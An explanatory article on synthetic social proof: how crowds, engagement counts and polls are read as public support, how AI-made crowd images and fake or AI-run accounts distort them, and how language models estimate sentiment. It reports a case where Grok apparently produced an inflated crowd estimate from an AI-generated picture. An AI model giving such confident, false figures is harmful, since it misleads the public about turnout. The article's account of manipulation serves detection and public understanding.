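# Synthetic social proof and AI estimates of public sentiment

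## How crowds, counts and polls are read as signs of public support

Social proof is the inference that something is right, good or popular because many others appear to support it. A tourist makes it when choosing a full restaurant over an empty one, and a member of parliament makes it when taking a long march as a sign of public support. The inference depends on visible signs of support, and anyone who wants a cause to look popular can fabricate these with pictures of crowds that never gathered, accounts with no real person behind them, bought likes, or letters to a regulator in the names of people who did not write them. These are synthetic social proof, and generative AI has made most of them cheap to produce.

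People and organisations also give posts, comments or survey questions to language models (the software behind chatbots) and ask them to estimate what the public thinks. A fake crowd can therefore distort both these estimates and a bystander's impression. The amount of distortion depends on what counts as public support and how much a crowd, a count or a poll reveals about it.

### A share of the population, and the traces it leaves

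Public opinion on whether a city should close its centre to cars, in the sense pollsters use, is the share of all adults in the city who would say yes. This includes people who never post, march or write to anyone, and nobody can observe it directly without asking everyone.

If public support means the share of a population that holds a view, an estimate of it can be wrong. McGregor, in *Social Media as Public Opinion*, instead treats public opinion as a social construction that the methods of measuring it help to create. This view has some merit, since a pollster who counts every adult once has a different public in mind from a reporter watching a square fill up. But if the method always creates what it measures, no estimate can be wrong, and it becomes hard to say what harm a fake crowd does.

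Observers mostly have only the traces of opinion that people chose to leave: turnout, posts, comments, survey answers, and the likes, shares and follows that platforms call engagement. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* that platform data record what users did but rarely which posts they saw and passed over. So 10,000 likes might come from half the people who saw a post or from one in five hundred.

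Politicians respond to demonstrations as signs of public support. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, showed 269 Belgian politicians versions of a television news item about a demonstration for a more humane asylum procedure. They varied how respectable the marchers looked, how far they agreed among themselves, how many there were and how committed they seemed. According to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*, aerial photographs showed about 500 people in the small march and more than 5,000 in the large one. Size and agreement had the most effect, changing how important the politicians thought the issue was, their position on it and what they intended to do, although the politicians' earlier views still had a large influence.

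Politicians have reason to take marches seriously, because a march shows how much people care, which a percentage leaves out. But 5,000 marchers are roughly one Belgian in 2,000, and their presence reveals little about what the rest think. Wouters and Walgrave also note that a group in the minority has an incentive to make politicians think its position is more popular than it is.

Journalists also read online counts as signs of public support. In *Watching the Democratic debate tonight*, McGregor (2019) analysed 385 news stories that used social media to report public opinion in the 2016 US presidential election, and interviewed 18 of the journalists. Nearly three quarters of the stories used posts or metrics to show who was ahead or behind. One reporter said they could name the winner of a debate the next morning from online mentions. In *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, 13 professionals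 from that year's presidential campaigns told McGregor that campaigns use the same material.

### When a majority is evidence

Even when all the signs of support are genuine, how much a visible majority proves depends on whether its members made up their minds separately. The "wisdom of crowds", in which the average of many judgments beats an expert's, works because separate people make separate mistakes, which tend to cancel. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, worry about AI personas because a single operator can be behind many voices that seem independent.

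Independence can also fail without deceit. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how with a small model, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) retells with three people called Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose a scheme is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and then they publicly declare for or against the scheme, one after another.

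Ann has only her hint, so she follows it. Suppose she declares in favour. Bob can work out that her hint was favourable. If his is too, he joins her. If his is unfavourable, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also declares in favour.

Carol has an unfavourable hint, but she knows that Ann's was favourable and that Bob's probably was. If hints are accurate with probability *p*, Bayes' rule gives a (1 + *p*)/3 chance that the scheme is good, or 57% when *p* is 70%. So Carol declares in favour despite her own hint, which is the right choice given what she knows. She would have done the same with a favourable hint, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as Carol, as is everybody after him. This is an information cascade, where people act the same way whatever their private information suggests. A thousand declarations of support may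 then provide no more evidence than the first two, and the second may have been decided by a coin toss.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. Even when the hints are barely better than chance, the probability that a cascade has begun after ten people is above 99.9%. When each hint has a 70% chance of being right, the formulas in the 1992 paper give about one chance in four that everyone ends up on the wrong side. A hundred people who pooled their hints and took the majority would almost never be wrong.

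Real publics are less orderly than the model. People don't declare their views in a fixed order, they talk to each other, and many political questions have no correct answer for a hint to point to. Cascades in the model are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence that a small piece of public news can reverse them. Still, later supporters in real publics seem to add less evidence than their number suggests. Fake supporters also don't need to outnumber anyone, because faking Ann and Bob is enough if others believe they are real.

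### The Music Lab experiment

Music Lab is the classic experiment on whether displayed popularity changes what people choose. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. Visitors randomly assigned to the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the others could also see how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

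The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. Because every world had the same songs and the same kind of visitor, differences between them had to come from chance and from visitors influencing each other. Outside an experiment, events play out only once, so nobody can tell whether a hit song would have succeeded a second time.

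In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads, and unpopular ones a smaller share, than in the independent condition. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the researchers strengthened the signal by listing the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Taste, if measured by a song's popularity in the independent condition, still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

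Every download in Music Lab was real, but the counts were still a poor guide to what visitors would have picked by themselves. Downloading a song is a low-stakes act, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people come to support a tax or a war. Salganik and colleagues suspected that social influence is far stronger outside their website, where marketing and media attention add to it, but they did not test this.

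### Why 1,000 people can beat a million posts

A pollster avoids much of this by choosing whom to ask and questioning each person separately. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on bogus respondents describes how the American polling organisation approximates this by sending letters to home addresses picked at random from a nearly complete national list. Nobody can sign up uninvited. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, usually recruited through online advertisements or sites that offer rewards, and their chances of selection are unknown. The same is true of people whose social media posts are collected, and they haven't all answered the same question.

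Chance alone makes a random sample differ a little from the population. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which for a percentage is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share who say yes and *n* the number of people in the sample. With an even split and 1,000 people it comes to 1.6 percentage points. Pollsters multiply it by 1.96 to get a 95% margin of error, here about plus or minus 3 points, which is the range where the true answer probably lies, or the "wiggle room" of Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The size of the population hardly matters, for which Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, has a good comparison: a cook who has stirred the soup well needs only a spoonful to taste it, whatever the size of the pot.

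This formula assumes a random sample, so the 0.1-point margin it gives for a million posts doesn't account for differences in who posts. Suppose that a city splits evenly on the car ban and that supporters are 20% more likely to post about it. Then 1.2 out of every 2.2 posts are in favour, or 54.5%. Collecting more posts narrows the margin of error but doesn't bring that figure closer to 50%, while a random sample of 1,000 people will usually land within 3 points of it.

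Meng put this into an exact identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that the data include, and σ measures how divided the population is (0.5 for an even split). The important term is ρ, the correlation, across the whole population, between holding the view and appearing in the data. Random selection keeps ρ very close to zero, but self-selection doesn't, and then more data helps little until nearly everybody is included.

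Even a very small correlation can make a large sample inaccurate. From a large survey before the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that ρ, the identity gives an error of 2.5 points for a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. A simple random sample of 400 has a standard error of the same size, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 randomly sampled ones.

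Covid vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to check surveys against official records, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official US figures. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. Its April estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses was 14 points too high by May. An Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from random addresses, was off by 4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

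Facebook had invited active users at random, so the error came from who used Facebook, who answered and how the survey team adjusted the results. Even after adjustment, the survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. The error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the trend was wrong as well as the level. People who work with online counts sometimes say that the trend is sound even though the level may be off.

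*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes a similar case in India, where a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 responses was only as accurate as a random sample of 2. A smaller, carefully designed survey with 2,700 responses was only as accurate as a random sample of 9, so careful design doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

Polls that use probability samples also have a selection problem, because many of the people pollsters pick never answer. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. The stated margin of error doesn't include any error that remains after weighting. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the real margin at close to twice the stated one.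 Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, checked 10,443 US general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, when 5% should have. Election pollsters also have to guess who will vote, which issue pollsters mostly don't, so some of that excess may not apply to issue polls.

Opt-in polls are less accurate on average than probability polls, with errors about twice as large in earlier Pew Research Center analyses. The two kinds can agree quite well on a topline, the percentage for the whole population. But opt-in polls have been badly wrong in estimates for young adults and for rare things such as support for political violence.

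### Putting a number on the misses

Comparing methods over many questions requires averaging their errors. Suppose a method misses by +1, −1 and +7 points on three questions. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and averages the sizes, which gives (1 + 1 + 7)/3 = 3 points. The root-mean-square error squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the root, giving √((1 + 1 + 49)/3) = 4.1 points. A method that missed by 3 points every time would score 3 on both. Root-mean-square error is therefore the better measure when a single large miss would do more harm than several small ones. Both measures need a benchmark for the truth, and for opinions, unlike vaccine doses, that benchmark is usually another poll.

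### Three routes to an AI estimate

A language model can label each post, comment or written survey answer as for, against or neither. A program then adds up the labels and calculates a percentage, for example that 62% of 40,000 posts favour a car ban. This is a percentage of posts, not people, so someone who wrote thirty of them counts thirty times unless the operator corrects for it.

The same texts can be given to a model to summarise. It might write that most residents welcome the ban while many shopkeepers worry about deliveries. The summary may contain no figures, so the reader has to take "most" and "many" as the estimate. A chatbot with web search typically summarises its search results in this way when somebody asks it what the public thinks.

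Simulating a poll does not require anyone's opinion on the question. The operator gives a model a survey question and a description of a person, such as a 58-year-old shopkeeper who votes conservative, and the model answers as that person. Each such answer is called a simulated respondent. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions that match the census produces a table that looks like a poll. Pew Research Center calls this practice "silicon sampling". The answers come from the descriptions and the model's training.

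Researchers can simulate behaviour in the same way. Peng and colleagues built 558 artificial users from the profiles of real people on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. At each step, the model received a user's profile, that user's eight latest actions and a set of posts with their running totals of likes and reshares. It then chose between reading, liking, reposting and quoting. This produced a log of simulated engagement, in which each new like raised the count shown to the next artificial user.

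## AI-made and AI-altered pictures of crowds

Someone who wants to exaggerate the size of a crowd can generate pictures of a rally that never took place, edit footage of a real march to add people, or give genuine footage of a large march a false date or place. Relabelling old footage needs no AI and is still used regularly. All three methods create false social proof, but they leave different traces, so a check that exposes a generated rally may miss edited footage.

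### Generated, altered and recycled crowds

In the weeks before the Makerfield by-election of June 2026, in the north of England, a picture that appeared to show thousands of people in Wigan rallying against Reform UK spread on X, Facebook and Bluesky. The fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in *Fake image of ‘anti-Reform’ rally in Wigan shared ahead of by-election* that the large square in the picture doesn't exist. The picture also included a shopping centre that had already been demolished, and much of the area was a construction site. Some placards had garbled text, and other banners belonged to a civil war re-enactment society and to Mensa, the high-IQ society. The real protests against Reform in the town had reportedly drawn about 60 people.

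In the Dhaka case, supporters of the Awami League, Bangladesh's former governing party, held a real march through part of the city early on the morning of 15 April 2025. News footage shows fewer than a hundred people with visible gaps between them. In versions edited with AI, thousands fill the street. Munmun's *AI Used to Inflate Crowds in Awami League Rally Video* found that one unlabelled version had nearly 400,000 views and more than 1,500 shares on Facebook. The editing kept the real buildings, half-built footbridge and banner text, but it turned two men into women and blurred the names on the buses.

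Recycled footage misrepresented the size of the Unite the Kingdom march, an anti-immigration demonstration in London on 16 May 2026. Police estimated that around 60,000 people took part, compared with 110,000 to 150,000 at the previous march in September 2025. Posts captioned "London today" showed a huge crowd crossing Westminster Bridge. The 2026 route never crossed the river, as Full Fact noted in *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend’s march* (2026), and the same clip had been online since the September march. The clip showed real people at an earlier march of the same name, but it hid a fall in turnout of roughly half.

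People also mix these methods. In a Thai-language fact check, the public broadcaster Thai PBS (2026) found that a clip of a supposed mass protest in Thailand combined footage from India, a picture that was probably AI-made, and scenes from a 2025 Thai protest.

Generated crowds were still spreading in November 2026. Anika K (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Shared To Show INDIA Bloc's Rally at Ramlila Maidan*, traced a picture of an opposition rally in Delhi to OpenAI's tools, although the rally was real. Later that month, an AI-generated video of marchers with Union Jacks and St George's flags got thousands of shares, according to Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026). Genuine engagement with such pictures can add a second sign of popularity. Full Fact reported in *Image of crowd waving Union Jacks isn't from recent London protest* that a Facebook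 post with an almost certainly AI-made picture of a London crowd had 130,000 "like" and "love" reactions.

Opposing sides in the same conflict use fakes. In January 2026 Iran's government cut off the internet to suppress demonstrations, and AI-made protest videos circulated in place of real footage. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that supporters of the regime shared AI-made videos of large counter-demonstrations. A blackout probably helps fakers by removing genuine pictures that would compete with theirs or that checkers would use for comparison.

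A fake picture of a crowd doesn't show that the real crowd was small. A false photograph of Philadelphia's "No Kings" march went viral in March 2026, on a day when, according to early counts cited by Broad Street Review, at least 8 million people joined more than 3,000 protests across the United States.

### Do altered pictures change estimates of size?

Scholz and Weidmann (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving?*, tested whether altering a picture of a crowd changes how people judge the crowd. They started with 814 authentic images from eight protest movements in Chile and Lebanon, with at least ten for each event, and used two kinds of AI model to make the crowds look larger or smaller. A segmentation model marks which parts of a picture show people, the sky or a building. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, can then repaint a chosen part, adding people to an empty street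 or replacing marchers with paving.

Participants estimated the size of the crowd in a series of social media images. Compared with the unmodified photographs, they gave higher estimates when the crowd had been enlarged and lower estimates when it had been reduced.

Unsurprisingly, a fuller street leads to a higher guess. The result is more informative about detection, because participants who noticed the edits could have discounted them but evidently didn't do so enough to remove the effect. The result for reduced crowds also matters because a government that wants a protest to look weak can thin out the picture, and viewers may be less likely to suspect a picture of a half-empty street than one of a packed square.

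Software that estimates turnout from pictures has a similar weakness. *Image as Data* (2018) estimated the size of protests by adding up the faces in protest photographs from one place on one day. For the 2017 Women's March in the United States, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of other attendance estimates. The method works because a larger protest produces more photographs with more faces in them. If marchers in a town post ten pictures with twelve faces each, the count is 120. A single generated picture with 240 recognisable faces would triple it.

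Chatbots can make a related mistake by estimating the size of a crowd from an AI-made or AI-altered picture. On the day of the 2026 London march, a post on X contrasted the police figure with an estimate of 200,000 to 400,000 people, which Grok, X's chatbot, had supposedly made from one photograph. Malashenko (2026), in *Image Of Crowds Does NOT Show 'Unite The Kingdom' Rally In London*, found that the picture was months older than the march and carried a watermark from Google's AI tools. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) reports that other people had passed it off as a Shakira concert on Copacabana Beach.

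Grok's figure was implausible even for a real photograph. Milad Haghani, an expert on crowds at the University of Melbourne, told Full Fact that a million people would pack 40 Westminster Bridges laid end to end. At 25,000 people per bridge, the crowd Grok estimated in this one picture would have filled between 8 and 16 bridges. London's police also base their estimates on the area a crowd occupies, combining drone, helicopter and CCTV footage with estimates of how densely people are standing.

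### What turnout does to onlookers

A person can believe that a march was twice its actual size without changing their opinion of its cause. Scholz and Weidmann measured estimates of size, so evidence about opinions has to come from other research.

The most direct test comes from Germany. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) ran two survey field experiments around large climate demonstrations during a national election campaign, testing how politically interested people responded to learning that thousands had protested. Learning this raised the movement's perceived efficacy (the belief that it can achieve something), especially among more involved participants. It may also have raised their confidence in their own ability to take part in politics. It didn't change their environmental attitudes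 or voting intentions.

Politically interested people have probably already made up their minds about climate policy, so a less engaged group might have moved more. By contrast, *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* describes a rise in public concern in Germany after protests by three climate movements. The two results are compatible, because a protest can put a subject in the news and make people worry about it even if the number of marchers adds little. People can also become more worried about the climate without changing their vote.

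Expected turnout can make supporters more or less willing to join a protest. Hager, Hensel and Hermle gave supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning German movement either low or high official estimates of turnout before two protests that each faced a counter-protest. When their own side's expected turnout was higher, left-leaning supporters became more willing to protest and right-leaning supporters less willing. The size of the opposing side made no difference. The researchers attribute the difference between left and right to stronger social motives on the left. The study covered only two pairs of protests, so this difference may not apply elsewhere.

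If it does apply, some fakes could backfire. Two weeks before the September 2025 march in London, a picture of a vast crowd with British flags appeared on X. Lead Stories (2025), an American fact-checking site, found another post that used the picture to predict that a million people would attend. Given Hager and colleagues' result, such a prediction could persuade some right-leaning supporters that they aren't needed.

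Politicians may respond to fabricated crowds more than the public does. The size of a march swayed the Belgian politicians in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, so a fake picture of a crowd could influence policy without changing any voter's mind, if politicians believe it. But politicians can ask the police how many people came, so a fake picture is less likely to mislead them about a large march in a capital than about a small one elsewhere.

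### Real crowds called fake

Convincing fakes also give people a reason to reject genuine pictures. On 7 August 2024, Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president, held a rally at an aircraft hangar in Detroit. Her campaign put the crowd at 15,000. Donald Trump, her opponent, claimed that nobody had been at the plane and that she had "A.I.'d" a picture of the crowd. But thousands of people had been there, including one of the reporters for NPR's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally* (2024). Attendees and news organisations had photographed the crowd from many angles.

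Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the disputed photograph through two computer models and found no sign that it had been generated or manipulated. The distorted hands that some users pointed to came from a low-resolution copy. Once people know that fakes are possible, somebody who dislikes a real recording can dismiss it as fake, a problem that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in 2018.

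Trump's opponents have made the same mistake. After his rally in Hebron, Kentucky, on 11 March 2026, a post on Threads claimed that the crowd behind him was AI-made, citing its absence from the phone screens of people in the audience. Payne (2026), in *Crowd Behind Trump At Kentucky Rally Was NOT AI-Generated*, explains that the television camera faced Trump head-on, while people on the floor pointed their phones upwards, over the heads of the crowd behind him and at a white wall. Video from the side of the hall shows the podium, the crowd and the wall together.

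Critics of the June 2025 military parade in Washington claimed that a Pentagon photograph of spectators was made by AI. NewsGuard's *Liberals Wrongly Claim Large Crowd at Military Parade Was AI* compared the photograph with seven other pictures and found crowds of similar size.

A genuine photograph can still mislead about turnout. According to NPR, Harris's campaign contrasted a full arena at her Atlanta rally with pictures of Trump's rally in the same arena, taken while people were still arriving. No test for AI would catch this, because the photographs were real and only their timing was misleading.

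### How checkers decide

The best evidence is usually footage that other people shot at the same place and time, which will show the same crowd. Such footage settled the Detroit and Kentucky cases. This check works best for large events in places with a free press and a working internet. A small march at 7:30 in the morning may have only one or two recordings, so a lack of other pictures proves little.

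Checking the geography was enough to expose the Wigan picture and the old clip of Westminster Bridge. That check fails for edited footage like the Dhaka video, which shows a real street. Garbled signs and distorted faces are useful clues, but the Dhaka banner was legible, and real photographs can look strange after compression.

A reverse image search finds earlier copies of a picture. If one predates the event, the caption is wrong, whether or not AI was involved. Searching for still frames from an edited video can also turn up the original, as Munmun's search did with the Dhaka footage. The method can't find an original for a new picture generated entirely by AI, because none exists.

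Watermarks provide evidence about the tool behind a picture. Google's AI tools place an invisible watermark called SynthID in the images they make or edit. Full Fact also found SynthID in the Wigan picture, which came from OpenAI's tools. A picture may still be AI-made or AI-altered if a check finds no SynthID, since the maker may have used a tool that doesn't add it.

Finding an AI watermark in a picture doesn't prove that the event it shows is false either. In March 2026 the news agency AFP (2026) examined a sharp picture of a pilot that matched reports of Kuwait mistakenly shooting down three US warplanes. A check for Google's AI came back positive, but AFP also found an earlier, blurry copy that verification tools judged to be real. Somebody had probably used AI to sharpen a genuine photograph. Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI professor at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that such enhancement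 can make a crowd look larger. A checker who finds a watermark in a crowd picture therefore still has to work out what the AI changed.

AI detectors look for statistical patterns in a picture to estimate whether a generator made it. For the picture of the crowd that Grok supposedly counted, one detector gave a score of 68% and another gave 99%. These scores are hard to interpret, partly because the chance that a flagged picture is fake depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that one crowd picture in twenty is AI-made, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. Out of 2,000 pictures, it will flag 95 fakes and 95 real photographs. A flag is therefore not enough to call a rally fake, though it is a good reason to look for another camera angle.

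Ordinary users can also get better at spotting manipulated images. *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media* reports a randomised experiment in which feedback improved participants' detection. Adding educational material brought no significant further gain.

### Labels and the pictures without them

Platforms that label AI-made pictures will miss some, and users may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve posts, mostly about politics, six with real news photographs and six with images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label on three randomly chosen AI images, "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the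 event in each picture had really happened, on a scale the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

Both labels lowered the ratings of images that carried them by about 0.09 (0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations), and the wording made no detectable difference. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations) once people had seen a label elsewhere, about a fifth of the size of the direct effect.

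The evidence that unlabelled fakes benefited is less clear. The increase for real photographs was 0.024, which is a good thing if people tend to doubt genuine pictures. The increase for unlabelled AI images was 0.011, too small to distinguish from zero, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two increases differed. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and only 27 of them placed themselves on the political right.

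Even on the more worrying assumption, that unlabelled fakes gain the full 0.019, labelling reduces total belief in fakes if a platform labels more than about 17% of them. This is the share *c* above which 0.091*c* is greater than 0.019(1 − *c*). The calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful, so labelling could still fail to reduce overall harm if the fake that everybody saw was left unlabelled.

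AI labels suit pictures of altered crowds less well than pictures of invented ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether an event took place, and a viewer of the Dhaka video would have been right to answer yes. A useful label would have to explain that most of the marchers shown in the real march were fake. Meta's policy, as Munmun describes it, puts a visible label on fully AI-generated content but puts the notice for partly edited content in the post's menu, where users see it only if they open the menu.

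## Fake accounts, bought engagement and AI-run personas

Fake accounts can help a fake picture of a crowd reach an audience by providing its first shares, along with likes, followers and approving comments. They can do the same for a slogan or a politician. Usually, an operator makes or buys accounts and has them react to the same posts. The platform's ranking system, which chooses what each user sees, treats these reactions as a sign of interest and shows the posts to more people. Some of those people are real, and they add their own likes and shares.

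Fake engagement is astroturfing when a hidden sponsor uses it to make a campaign look like the spontaneous action of ordinary people. But many buyers of fake engagement just want to sell something.

### The price of an account

Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, to confirm that a person is behind it. Companies with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes, so the price of a code is a rough guide to the price of a fake account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks this price daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

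In the year to July 2025, an SMS code to verify a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules keep prices high in Japan and Australia. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

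A high national price for fake accounts only helps if the accounts have to come from that country. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election and few users will notice. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the account's phone number, which shows its country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations caused the increase, which is plausible, but the buyers can't be identified from prices alone.

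The advertised price also doesn't account for failed verifications. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, the codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and those from another more than 90%. If buyers pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate makes a working account nearly five times as expensive as advertised. Much of the difference comes from virtual phone numbers, which are cheap but blocked by many platforms.

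### What fake engagement costs and how long it lasts

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see how platforms respond. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, describe the latest round, from September to November 2025. They published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 fake engagements. Prices were low, and €10 could buy 156,000 fake views on X.

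| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok in different places. The platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. The 50% is a simple average of seven very different rates, and it falls to 43% without VKontakte.

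Removing a fake account doesn't necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte deleted almost all of the accounts, yet 70% of the engagement stayed up, and on Bluesky all of it did. People scrolling past a post see the number of likes and rarely check who gave them, so for social proof, how much engagement remains matters more than how many accounts were deleted. Sellers delivered about three quarters of the orders within 72 hours, when a post is usually getting most of its attention, so a clean-up four weeks later may come too late to change what most viewers saw.

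No platform removed more than a quarter of the surviving fake accounts that the researchers reported. X removed only 2.5%, but it had already deleted most of the fake accounts, and the rest were probably harder to identify. TikTok cleaned up the posts the researchers showed it but left similar activity on the other posts.

Elsewhere, these accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material. They also posted political content, including attacks on the Biden administration on X, criticism of Donald Trump on Bluesky, and praise for China's military on several platforms. A politician with fake followers didn't necessarily pay for them, since a supporter or an opponent could have.

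Sellers usually take cryptocurrency, which makes the size of the market hard to measure. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit found that one seller, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 over 26 months, or roughly $10,000 a month. That total covers only the payment address that investigators could link to the seller.

### From bought reactions to a real audience

Ranking systems use the reactions of earlier users to predict what later ones will like. Campaigns exploit this by posting simultaneously, flooding a hashtag or having a ring of accounts share each other's posts, as Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Real users can then spread these posts further, much as visitors to Music Lab downloaded songs that already had many downloads.

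The NATO centre's experiment measured what sellers delivered and what platforms removed, but not any extra audience, so it is harder to say how many real viewers a thousand bought likes bring. Its test of advertising shows that ads can get many views without looking popular. For €130, ads placed from bought accounts got 206,234 views but only 200 likes. The team then spent another €121 on 17,442 fake comments, which could make such an ad look widely discussed. Instagram let through more than three times as many comments as the team had ordered, while TikTok let through none.

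Some newer fake accounts don't need to build an audience, because they comment under the posts of journalists and influencers who already have one. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, studied the discussion of Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025 and classified 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake. Its system is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check this figure.

There is better evidence that real users spread material from fake accounts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied a Russian operation that posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. Few people followed its accounts. Most exposure to foreign influence accounts came from retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed, and this share had reached 75–80% by election day.

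### The AI-generated Trump supporters of 2026

In January 2026 The New York Times began tracking TikTok videos in which AI-generated people praised Donald Trump. It found at least 304 accounts, according to *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), the newspaper's article as reprinted by The Star. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. The accounts the reporters reviewed had no AI label, and the comments suggested that many viewers thought the people were real. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers and some posts had more than 500,000 views, though bots may have inflated these numbers. Trump reposted a video from at least one of the accounts.

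Many of the accounts were clearly linked. Several clusters used the same captions, profile pictures and sound effects, and the same woman in a purple top and a wheelchair appeared on more than one account. These overlaps don't show that all 304 accounts had the same owner.

The reporters couldn't establish who ran the accounts. TikTok reviewed them and found "zero indication of covert influence operations", concluding that they belonged to spammers who wanted engagement. TikTok can see data that outsiders can't, but it also has an interest in giving that answer. Daniel Schiff of Purdue likewise thinks that many such influencers use politics to make money. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes one whose profile led to a shop selling Trump-themed artwork for up to $500, and another, presented as a female soldier, who had nearly a million followers before Instagram suspended the account.

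A 22-year-old medical student in India who goes by "Sam" ran the Instagram account "Emily Hart", which posed as a blonde Trump supporter, KQED and WIRED reported. According to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), he made a few thousand dollars a month. NDTV quotes him as saying that he worked 30 to 50 minutes a day, that his videos got between 3 and 10 million views each, and that "The algorithm loved it." These are his own figures, and his case doesn't show who ran the other accounts.

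Profit also seems to drive a related business that uses real people. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) reports on "ghost creators", actors who reach millions of viewers by reading AI-written scripts in nearly identical videos attacking Democrats.

Fake supporters look the same to a viewer whether a spammer, a political party or a foreign government runs them. If the aim is money, the number of fake supporters mainly reflects which audience is profitable. The Times found no similar left-leaning network, but that may have more to do with profit than with how popular either side is.

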